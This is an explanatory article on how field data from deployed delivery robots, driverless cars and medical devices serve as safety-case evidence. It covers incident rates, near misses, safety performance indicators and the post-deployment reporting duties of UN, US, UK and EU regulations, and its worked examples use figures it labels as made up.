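# Operational data from deployed robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems as safety evidence

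## Safety cases and the data that deployed machines produce

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and developers of driverless cars and robots now write them too. Once a machine enters service, its operational data can strengthen or undermine the safety case. These data include records of crashes and near misses, monitoring logs, and the number of miles or hours the machine has operated.

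Most of the public evidence on the subject comes from driverless cars. A driverless car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. A full safety case for an ADS is large, so a simpler machine makes a better first example.

### A delivery robot's safety case

Small wheeled robots already carry meals and groceries along pavements. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) lists Los Angeles, Miami and Jersey City among the places where DoorDash and Uber Eats have launched them. Imagine a firm that wants to run such a robot in one town. Cut down to its bones, and with made-up figures, the firm's safety case might look like this:

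- Top claim: the robot is acceptably safe for delivering groceries on the town's pavements, in daylight, at walking pace.
- Sub-claim A: it injures a pedestrian less than once per million kilometres.
- Sub-claim B: it enters a road only if it can reach the far side before any vehicle arrives.
- Evidence for A: braking tests, plus 20,000 km of supervised trips without an injury.
- Evidence for B: trials in which the sensors picked up every approaching car at 60 metres or more, and timings of 5 seconds to cross the widest road on the routes.
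- Assumption: no vehicle on those roads goes faster than 40 km/h.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these pieces. For B, the argument is arithmetic. A car at 40 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to cover 60 metres, and by then the robot is across. At 50 km/h the car takes 4.3 seconds and arrives while the robot is still in the road. The sub-claim fails if the car is going faster than about 43 km/h, so the whole argument about crossing depends on how fast other people drive.

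Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define an assumption in the same way, as a claim that someone asserts without justifying it. They also use defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it. A video of the robot rolling out in front of a van would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be a reason to think sub-claim B is false. Evidence that every sensor trial took place in dry weather would be an undercutting defeater, because the firm would have weaker grounds for believing B, even though B might still be true.

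Under UL 4600, the main standard for evaluating autonomous products, such an argument is valid if every claim has evidence and the evidence itself rests on factual, objective data, as summarised in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026). The imaginary firm's argument would fail this test because nobody has measured the speed of the cars, and 20,000 km without an injury is weak support for sub-claim A. A robot that injured someone every 100,000 km on average, ten times as often as claimed, would still have about an 80% chance of completing the same trips without injuring anyone.

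### Hazards, exposure and near misses

ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) builds on these definitions in describing the safety case of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It sorts hazards by whether they arise in the machine's architecture (a blind spot caused by sensor placement), its driving behaviour (passing too close to people) or the service around it (badly secured cargo), and a grocery robot can have all three kinds.

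The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For the robot, these are the town's pavements, in daylight, at walking pace.

Exposure is the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened, and the right unit depends on the type of incident. Kilometres work well enough for injuries to pedestrians. But danger from cars arises only at crossings, so a robot that covers 1,000 km circling one block has no exposure to it. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. For example, two collisions with cars in 400,000 crossings give a rate of one per 200,000 crossings.

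An incident is an event in operation that harmed people or property. A near miss caused no harm but could have done so in slightly different circumstances. The threshold for a near miss is a matter of choice. Waymo's 2023 paper uses the broader category of "conflict", which covers crashes and road departures, situations in which someone had to take evasive action to avoid one, and unsafe proximity. Most people would call the evasive manoeuvres and close passes near misses. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use "mishap" for whatever event an assessor wants to predict. They remark that an assessor would ideally count every potential accident but may have to settle for serious accidents because only those are logged.

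### What testing before release misses

Older safety cases could rely on systems behaving predictably. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical pattern. Designers write a precise specification, analysts list the ways the system can fail, and tests and proofs establish that it behaves as specified. The same inputs give the same outputs, and once the system has passed, the justification largely holds until the next design change. Machine learning disrupts this pattern. The paper is mostly about generative AI, but its point also applies to a robot's pedestrian detector, because engineers did not write the rule that separates a child from a litter bin and so cannot check it line by line.

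The remaining option is to try the system out, but trials produce too little data when the harm is rare. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, according to the figure Bishop and his co-authors use. A test fleet that drove two million miles would most likely record no deaths, whether it was as safe as those drivers or ten times as dangerous.

A machine's operating conditions can also change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that stays in one city, with the same software, from winter into summer. The mix of rain, darkness, glare and traffic changes, and in the paper's illustration, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter total and 9% of the summer total. The car's overall failure rate can therefore change even if it handles each scenario as it did before. A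 firm that tested in summer and launched in November would see a higher failure rate than it had in testing.

Some changes come from the operator. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift", in which small trade-offs between safety and performance, harmless at first, gradually reduce the safety margins. The system still appears safe but runs at a higher risk than the approved level. The grocery firm might drift by letting the last delivery of the day run a little later into dusk each month.

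Updates can make safety evidence out of date. A developer may retrain a model after it has been tested, and Lee and colleagues point out that a model from an outside supplier can change without its user having any control over it. Evidence can also become invalid while the system is still operating safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a shift in the incoming data that invalidates the calibration of a runtime threshold, such as the confidence level below which a robot stops and calls for help.

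### Three jobs, three kinds of record

Operational data can help with these gaps by supporting a claim about how often harm occurs, testing an assumption made before release, or revealing a hazard that nobody listed. A record that is excellent for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Sub-claim A is about how often harm occurs. To support it, the firm needs a count of every injury, one fixed definition of "injury", and the total distance. Completeness matters much more than detail about each trip, because there are so few injuries that one missing report can halve the rate. Waymo publishes data of this kind on its safety page, where it reports crash rates at several levels of severity over 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026 and compares them with the rates for human drivers.

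Testing the assumption about 40 km/h requires different data, namely the speeds of cars at the crossings the robot uses, at the hours it uses them. The robot's own sensors could log these from the first day, without waiting for an injury. If a hundred cars pass at 50 km/h in the first week, the assumption is false and sub-claim B fails with it, even if nobody has been hurt. A year without injuries would leave the assumption untested, because the fast cars may by chance not have come at a dangerous moment. Engineers use the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a claim like this. Developers can even start collecting data before a component can cause harm. *CUBICS* (2026) describes "shadow mode", in which a machine-learning component runs in the field with no safety-relevant effect on the machine while developers gather statistics on it.

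Now suppose the robot halts on a dropped kerb, unsure about an obstacle, and a wheelchair user cannot get off the road. There is no contact, perhaps no injury, and the cars all stay within 40 km/h, so neither the injury count nor the speed log records the event. A complaint to the firm would record it, and so would video of the four-minute stop, if someone kept it and watched it. Exposure hardly matters for finding hazards, because one report is enough to put a hazard on the list. The firm needs free text and raw recordings, and people who review them without a fixed checklist. Waymo's 2023 paper calls this process "discovery". The company's Field Safety programme, which monitors operations for new sources of risk, can lead to a partial or complete suspension of the service.

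Reusing data from one job for another can cause errors that are hard to see. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor inside a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening for no reason or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind. A coarser log of the same history would record four failures but not their kind, so an assessor could not tell whether none, some or all of them were dangerous manoeuvres let through. Salako and Muhammad find that even conservative use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

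The firm also cannot always add the detail afterwards. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. To determine that, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using sensor data from just before the intervention.

### Confirmation or main evidence

Developers and assessors agree that operators should collect operational data, but disagree about how much a safety case should rely on it. On its data page, Waymo describes its crash comparisons as "retrospective validation" and says that it uses its safety case to judge whether a system is ready.

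*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes that determination. Waymo assesses each candidate release against twelve criteria, which range from cybersecurity to collision-avoidance tests that use a model of an attentive human driver as the benchmark. The owner of each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also sets the conditions in which the release can operate, how fast it spreads across the fleet, and a mileage cap to limit exposure. Monitoring after launch then shows whether the release performs as predicted.

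Someone has to decide whether to approve a release before it carries any passengers, and Waymo acknowledges in its 2023 paper that high confidence in measures such as crash counts takes years to build. Field data can therefore validate a release only in retrospect, but they are also evidence for approving the next one. One of the twelve criteria is a predicted collision rate, which Waymo computes partly from collisions and near collisions in past operation. Only the first release of a new machine has to be approved without such data.

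Outsiders also have limited ways to check a judgement made in advance. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness, and Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, finds that systematic methods for evaluating finished safety cases are underdeveloped.

Researchers who work on Bayesian assessment, a statistical way of updating confidence as evidence comes in, give operational data a larger role. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argued in 2022 that machine learning undermines the mature methods for verifying conventional software, so safety arguments for driverless cars must depend on empirical evidence. Testing first gives limited confidence, which is enough to operate a small fleet, and that fleet's safe record then justifies a larger one. They also note that older industries never settled how much weight to give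 statistics. Western civil aviation regulators accept good development practice as assurance against software design faults, without statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for a second, independent argument that includes statistical testing, which the three researchers consider more realistic.

Their later paper gets closer to the crux. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start from the fact that careful assessments made before operation are sometimes badly wrong, and name the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion, and sure that if they are mistaken it is no worse than one in a thousand. The bound they can honestly put on the risk of the next flight is then

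0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Proving an even lower figure with the same 99% confidence would barely move it. Operation without accidents does bring it down, though slowly. Strigini (2025) speaks of "surprise-free" operation under strict monitoring, which is a more demanding standard than the absence of crashes.

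The calculation seems sound, but two of its inputs, the 1% and the one in a thousand, are judgements. The 2024 paper itself calls for companies and regulators to study how often, and how badly, safety claims have failed in the past. Operational data is also not enough on its own. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which applies Bayesian methods to driverless cars, concludes that other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs about safety before the driving starts, so assessment before release is still needed. *CUBICS* reports that industry safety cases currently give numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest, since complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required.

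## What laws and standards require after deployment

Companies must collect much of their field data even if they doubt its value. Standards for medical devices and vehicles require manufacturers to keep checking their risk estimates after release, and laws in several places require them to report certain events to an authority. A standard is binding only when a law, a contract or a company's own commitment makes it binding, so good engineering practice often goes well beyond what a regulator can demand.

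### The loop that risk standards share

Most risk standards for long-lived products describe the same cycle. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each one, add controls, and release the product once the remaining risk is acceptable. They then monitor the product in use, compare what happens with their assumptions, and revise the risk assessment or the product to address any differences.

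ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, describes this cycle most clearly. The manufacturer records every step in a risk management file, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case for a vehicle. An annex splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Manufacturers can use field data to correct their estimate of either probability.

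Take a hospital infusion pump, with made-up figures. Before release, the manufacturer estimates that the pump will miss a blocked line once in 100,000 infusions, and that one missed blockage in 20 will harm the patient. The estimated risk is

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 2 million infusions,

which is inside the limit of one in a million that the manufacturer has set itself. Hospitals then run 500,000 infusions, and the service logs show 40 missed blockages where the estimate implied five. The new figure is

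40/500,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 250,000 infusions,

or four times the limit. There is still about a 13% chance that none of the 40 patients came to harm, so a manufacturer that counted only injuries might have noticed nothing. One that logged the missed blockages but not the number of infusions could not have done the sum.

ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to actively gather safety information about deployed devices from users, service staff, suppliers and public sources, including reports on similar devices. Reviewers then check whether the information reveals an unrecognised hazard, whether a known risk has become unacceptable, whether the device's benefits still justify the total remaining risk, and whether the state of the art has advanced. A pump whose safety record has not changed can therefore need a new assessment because competitors now build safer ones.

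If the answer to any of these is yes, the manufacturer must review the risk management file, decide whether to reassess old risks or assess new ones, and consider what to do about devices already in hospitals. Senior management must also consider whether the process that produced the wrong estimate needs changing. The standard requires the manufacturer to set its own limit of acceptable risk in advance.

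### The operating phase in vehicle standards

Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator crossing its threshold counts as evidence that a claim in the safety case, or the argument for that claim, is wrong. The standard also requires the developer to feed incidents and failed assumptions back into the safety case and to keep it up to date while the product is in service. It does not set an acceptable level of risk.

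ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though every component works to specification, as might happen when low winter sun blinds a robot's camera. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. Testing never finds all of these, so the standard requires the developer to design a field monitoring process before release. The developer uses it to find new conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and changes in the surroundings, such as a new traffic rule or a new kind of vehicle on the road. The developer evaluates each finding and may have to restrict the function until a fix is ready.

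ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before a topic is ready for a full standard. Its clause on operation concerns the trained model and the data used to develop it. If a scooter-hire scheme fills the town's pavements with vehicles that were rare in the training data, the evidence for the robot's detector no longer reflects the conditions in which it works. The developer has to notice this change, collect new data, and produce new evidence before putting a retrained model into service.

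A company could follow all of these standards without ever telling a regulator what it had found, because none of them sets a deadline for notifying an authority.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments have begun to make the loop a legal requirement for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), negotiators developed them in parallel so that their technical requirements would match.

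Vehicle rules fall under two international agreements because countries control vehicles differently. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, European authorities test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The 1958 agreement lets countries recognise each other's approvals. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, which has no such system.

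Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) expected them to enter into force in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July 2026 giving members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation would be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, so it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

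The Global Technical Regulation did not need this waiting period, but it binds no manufacturer directly. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. Sidley's lawyers thought that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. China's delegate, by contrast, described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks the forum's papers.)

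Both instruments require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to manage safety from development through operation on the road. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also present a safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. UN News reports that the ADS must match or exceed a competent human driver, but without a figure such as a maximum crash rate, an authority has to judge whether it does so from the manufacturer's argument.

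Japan's delegate told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is practical, because no track test could cover every vehicle, city and function that the rules apply to. But it places a heavy burden on the approval authority, which has to judge a long argument by the manufacturer. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists requirements in Regulation 185 without matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions without matching requirements. It raises the question of whether the forum should align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

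The third part is in-service monitoring and reporting. Manufacturers must have processes to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to authorities and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must report both "critical" and "significant" occurrences, so the duty extends beyond serious crashes. A GlobalAutoRegs entry places the list of occurrences in the first annex of the Global Technical Regulation and the third annex of Regulation 185. Working papers on the guidance to those annexes discuss these types:

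- failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when one is necessary (usually this means failing to come to a controlled stop);
- failure to meet the requirements for driving performance;
- performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk to safety;
- operation outside the ODD;
- maintenance and repair problems.

Manufacturers send short-term and periodic reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has settled its guidance on templates for both, safety performance indicators, and the confidentiality and publication of the information.

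How much this list reveals depends on how authorities interpret each item. SAE International, the engineers' association, pointed out in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A driverless car that stops across a tram line might therefore go unreported. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary of SAE's proposal, this is because the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location". The omission matters because automated vehicles normally respond to trouble by stopping, and the delivery robot caused its problem by stopping on a dropped kerb.

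Other proposals would tighten some of the reporting provisions and loosen others. One, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would make clear that manufacturers must report systematic or repeated deviations from the performance requirements, as well as departures from the remote assistance described in the safety case. For example, if a safety case assumes that a remote worker answers a stuck vehicle's call within ten seconds, but the answer regularly takes a minute, the manufacturer would have to report the difference even if no crash resulted. Another proposal, in a separate GlobalAutoRegs entry, would delete a reference to reductions in safety margins from the guidance on unreasonable risks. That would remove an explicit prompt to report the slow loss of margin known as practical drift. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also loosen the guidance on maintenance by replacing a statement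 of when manufacturers are expected to report with a list of examples of maintenance issues.

These disputes are over the wording of a guidance document, which cannot change the regulation itself. But the regulatory system has few numerical criteria, so inspectors will often turn to the guidance to decide whether a company should have filed a report. Experts are also preparing amendments to the rules on safety cases and in-service reporting, with proposals due by the end of October 2027 and final versions a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One problem they face is the end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan warns in its paper on the subject that engineers may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour and find the root cause of an accident. That would make a duty to investigate less useful.

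### Crash reporting in the United States

The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case, but since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes. It applies to named manufacturers and operators of vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance (systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) cites the agency's statutory power to demand information. NHTSA uses the order to find possible defects, and companies do not need the agency's approval of a safety argument before they start operating.

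Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) describes the order's original requirements. A company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and had to file an update on the tenth day. Other reportable crashes went into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. The duty applied if the system had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company could not leave out a crash because the system had handed over control a second before impact.

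NHTSA relaxed the order in its third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the serious crashes. Less serious ADS crashes still go into the monthly report, but property damage counts only if the company can reasonably expect it to exceed $1,000. If a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist on 3 March and its operator learns of it that day, one report is due by 8 March. Under the 2021 order, the first report was due on 4 March and an update on 13 March. If the taxi instead scrapes a parked car, causing $1,500 of damage, the report is due on 15 April. A $600 scrape that injures nobody does not need a report, and neither does a near miss.

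The $1,000 threshold can make comparisons between years misleading. If 40% of a fleet's reported crashes had caused no injury and less than $1,000 in damage, its count would have fallen by 40% when the threshold took effect in June 2025, with no change in how the cars drove.

The larger limitation is that the order does not require companies to report exposure, meaning how much their vehicles drive. NHTSA might learn that a company had 30 crashes, but not whether its cars drove one million miles or ten million over the same period. Researchers have therefore had to find mileage elsewhere and clean the crash reports before calculating rates. The order is still very useful to outsiders because NHTSA publishes the reports, except for details that companies successfully claim as confidential.

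Crash reports can also lead to action under older law. NHTSA can open a defect investigation, and a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and recall them. An operator may therefore have to repair its software because of what the reports show, but the order does not require it to work out which part of its safety case was wrong.

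In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports. It said its changes had reduced the burden on companies and focused the reports on safety-critical information. On 31 July 2026 the agency opened a public consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, data reporting and continuous monitoring of fleets. Comments close in July 2027 at the earliest. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace separate state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley.

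States can require data that the federal order does not. Under regulations that took effect in 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report collisions within ten days and to file an annual report of the times a human took over from the system and the miles driven. The mileage let outsiders calculate rates per mile, but the number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a careless one.

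### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives much of the monitoring work to the government. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must then arrange to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against those principles and publish the conclusions every year. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety-relevant information from the authorities or giving them false information can be a crime. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to learn how to reduce risk, without assigning blame.

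The Act leaves reporting deadlines and the list of data to secondary legislation, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act already gives the government the most useful power for correcting a mistaken approval, which is to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer drives safely and legally enough to count as self-driving.

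The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their preamble, on EUR-Lex, states that manufacturers must report relevant in-use data to the authorities that approve vehicle types. The detailed provisions require manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences without delay, to report within one month certain problems they need to remedy, and to submit a report every year. The annual report must show, among other things, that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. The same comparison is central to ISO 14971, and it requires more data than a crash log contains.

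Article 72 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate duty of post-market monitoring for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 9 requires the provider to use these data in a risk management process that continues for the system's whole life.

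Article 73 also requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

Most of this does not apply to driverless cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's type-approval law. Article 72 matters more for other physical products, such as lifts with AI safety components, but it is not yet in operation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, a category that includes most of the machines relevant here.

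| Regime | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Must they report exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Manufacturer | Safety authorities | Short-term and periodic reports | Indirectly, where an indicator is a rate |
| US Standing General Order, as amended in 2025 | Named manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | No |
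| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised companies; the government publishes an annual assessment | Government | Left to secondary legislation | Left to secondary legislation |
| EU type-approval rules for automated vehicles | Manufacturer | Approval and market surveillance authorities, and the European Commission | Without delay, within one month, or annually, depending on the occurrence | Indirectly, in comparing performance with the earlier assessment |
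| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (high-risk systems, not yet applicable) | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | Not in incident reports |

### Which rules require a revised safety case

UL 4600 has the most direct requirement, because a violated safety performance indicator challenges a specific claim in the safety case, and the developer must keep the whole case current. ISO 14971 similarly requires manufacturers to keep the risk management file current. Neither standard gives an outside authority the power to enforce it, but medical device regulators in Europe and the United States recognise ISO 14971 and can ask to see the file.

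Of these laws, the UN rules come closest to requiring manufacturers to update the safety case when new hazards emerge. They require a safety case and a process for learning from operation, and a manufacturer that did not add new hazards to its safety case would have trouble defending its safety management system in an audit. But manufacturers carry out this duty through their own procedures. Reporting an occurrence does not itself revise the safety case, and an authority may have to ask which claim has failed. The AI Act similarly requires providers to keep a risk management process up to date, but it does not require a safety case as such. The EU's vehicle rules at least require an annual comparison with the original assessment.

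The Standing General Order only collects incident reports. A company can meet every deadline in it without revising an assumption that its own crashes have disproved. The order has still produced far more public evidence than the newer regimes, which have barely begun to operate. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

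None of these laws sets a crash rate, number of near misses or size of discrepancy at which a manufacturer must reopen its safety case. One reason to avoid a single number is that a shuttle at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway pose different risks. The manufacturer therefore has to choose its own measurements and thresholds, and an authority can hold it to them only if the manufacturer wrote them down before the data came in.

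## Choosing what to measure

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) presents a method, developed at the University of York, that derives each measurement from something in the safety case that could turn out to be wrong. A manufacturer that picks its own measurements will be tempted to start instead with whatever its machines already log, such as the speed, braking and sensor readings that a driverless car records continuously. That data may be unrelated to any claim in the safety case, and it may not cover an important claim.

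### From a claim to a monitor

Engineers begin with the finished safety case and examine its claims, evidence, assumptions and description of where the machine will work. For each, they ask what could foreseeably happen in service to defeat it. They record each answer as a "challenge claim", which is hypothetical at release and would undermine the safety case if it came true. Then they name the evidence that would show it had come true. For each item of evidence, they specify a monitor (what to watch), a criterion (how to judge what they see) and a trigger (the value that counts against the safety case).

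The York paper applies this to a car's pedestrian detector. One claim is that the detector meets its safety requirement, and the challenge is that it falls short on the road. The monitor is the number of pedestrians missed across the fleet, the criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the test result. The trigger works as an early warning because the detector comfortably beat the requirement in testing, so a rate 10% higher would still meet it.

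The paper lists nine monitors for this example, and several need no new sensor. One checks the software version, because the evidence about the detector's development does not cover unapproved versions. Another reads the camera's maintenance record and triggers six months after the last calibration. Others collect bug reports, incident reports from operators and notices of hardware changes.

The same steps work for the imaginary grocery robot. Sub-claim B was that the robot enters a road only if it can reach the far side before any vehicle arrives.

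| Part of the safety case | What could defeat it in service | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle goes faster than 40 km/h | Drivers break the speed limit | Speed of each approaching car | Any car above 40 km/h |
| The sensors pick up every car at 60 metres or more | Rain, dirt or a parked van hides a car | Distance at which the robot first detects each car | Any first detection closer than 60 metres |
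| The robot crosses in 5 seconds | A heavy load or a worn motor slows it | Duration of each crossing | Any crossing longer than 5 seconds |
| The crossing times cover the widest road on the routes | A planner adds a new route | Record of route changes | Any road wider than the one in the trials |

When a trigger fires, engineers work out which parts of the safety case it affects. A rise in missed pedestrians might mean that the tests were unrepresentative, that a sensor has degraded, or that someone chose a bad trigger. The engineers then either record a rebuttal, such as evidence that a second type of sensor caught the people the camera missed, or restrict the machines until they have a fix. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest that a lack of significant incidents could support a rebuttal. That seems weak, because serious harm is so rare that a period without incidents is poor evidence.

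Some monitors are hard to build because a detector cannot report what it failed to detect. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, make this point with the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. They suggest substitutes that the car can measure, such as the detector's estimated uncertainty or outside conditions that affect it, like weather and time of day. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a more direct monitor for traffic cones at roadworks. It divides the number of cones the detector missed by the number actually present within a set distance, and a ratio above a threshold counts as a violation. This works because the test runs in a simulator, which holds the true position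 of every cone. On a real road, someone would have to label recordings afterwards or check the detector against a better sensor.

The York method also produces monitors only for challenges that someone has foreseen. Schubert and colleagues, drawing on a German project with four prototype vehicles, add a bottom-up search in which the specialists who built each function list the ways it is known to fail, including undocumented faults. It is still unclear how much better the resulting monitors are than an experienced engineer's own list. The York paper demonstrates the method on a simplified example and leaves case studies by independent engineers to later work.

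### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs), but describes them so loosely that almost any number could qualify. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires an SPI to have a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. Under this definition, a metric missing any of these is an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI).

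Smooth cornering matters to passengers and makes a good key performance indicator (KPI). It may or may not correlate with a low crash rate, and it is a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if the safety case contains a claim about it. The share of objects a camera misses is more closely related to safety, but a figure of 1% on its own has no threshold. Whether it is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors catch. SPIs can also cover work other than driving, such as maintenance, which can be measured in mistakes per thousand repairs.

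Koopman and Kane say that a violated SPI falsifies its claim. This is true of the robot's assumption about speed, which a single car at 50 km/h disproves. Their own example shows that rates are less clear-cut. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. One car having such an incident does not prove that the fleet exceeds this budget, so someone has to look at the whole fleet's history. One incident in the fleet's first 10 million km would be unremarkable, because a fleet that exactly meets the budget has about a 10% chance of at least one. Two would be hard to put down to bad luck, because the chance of two or more is only about 0.5%.

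A claim can also be false while its SPI looks fine. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, treat this as one of several weak points in the argument that SPIs keep a safety case valid for the product's whole life. Companies usually leave that argument unstated. To support it, a company has to show that it chose enough of the right indicators, that it collects and analyses violations in time, and that its responses prevent harm. Each of these points needs its own support. The first, for instance, requires enough measures of harm to register every incident and near miss, enough early indicators to leave time to react, and coverage of all the important parts of the safety case.

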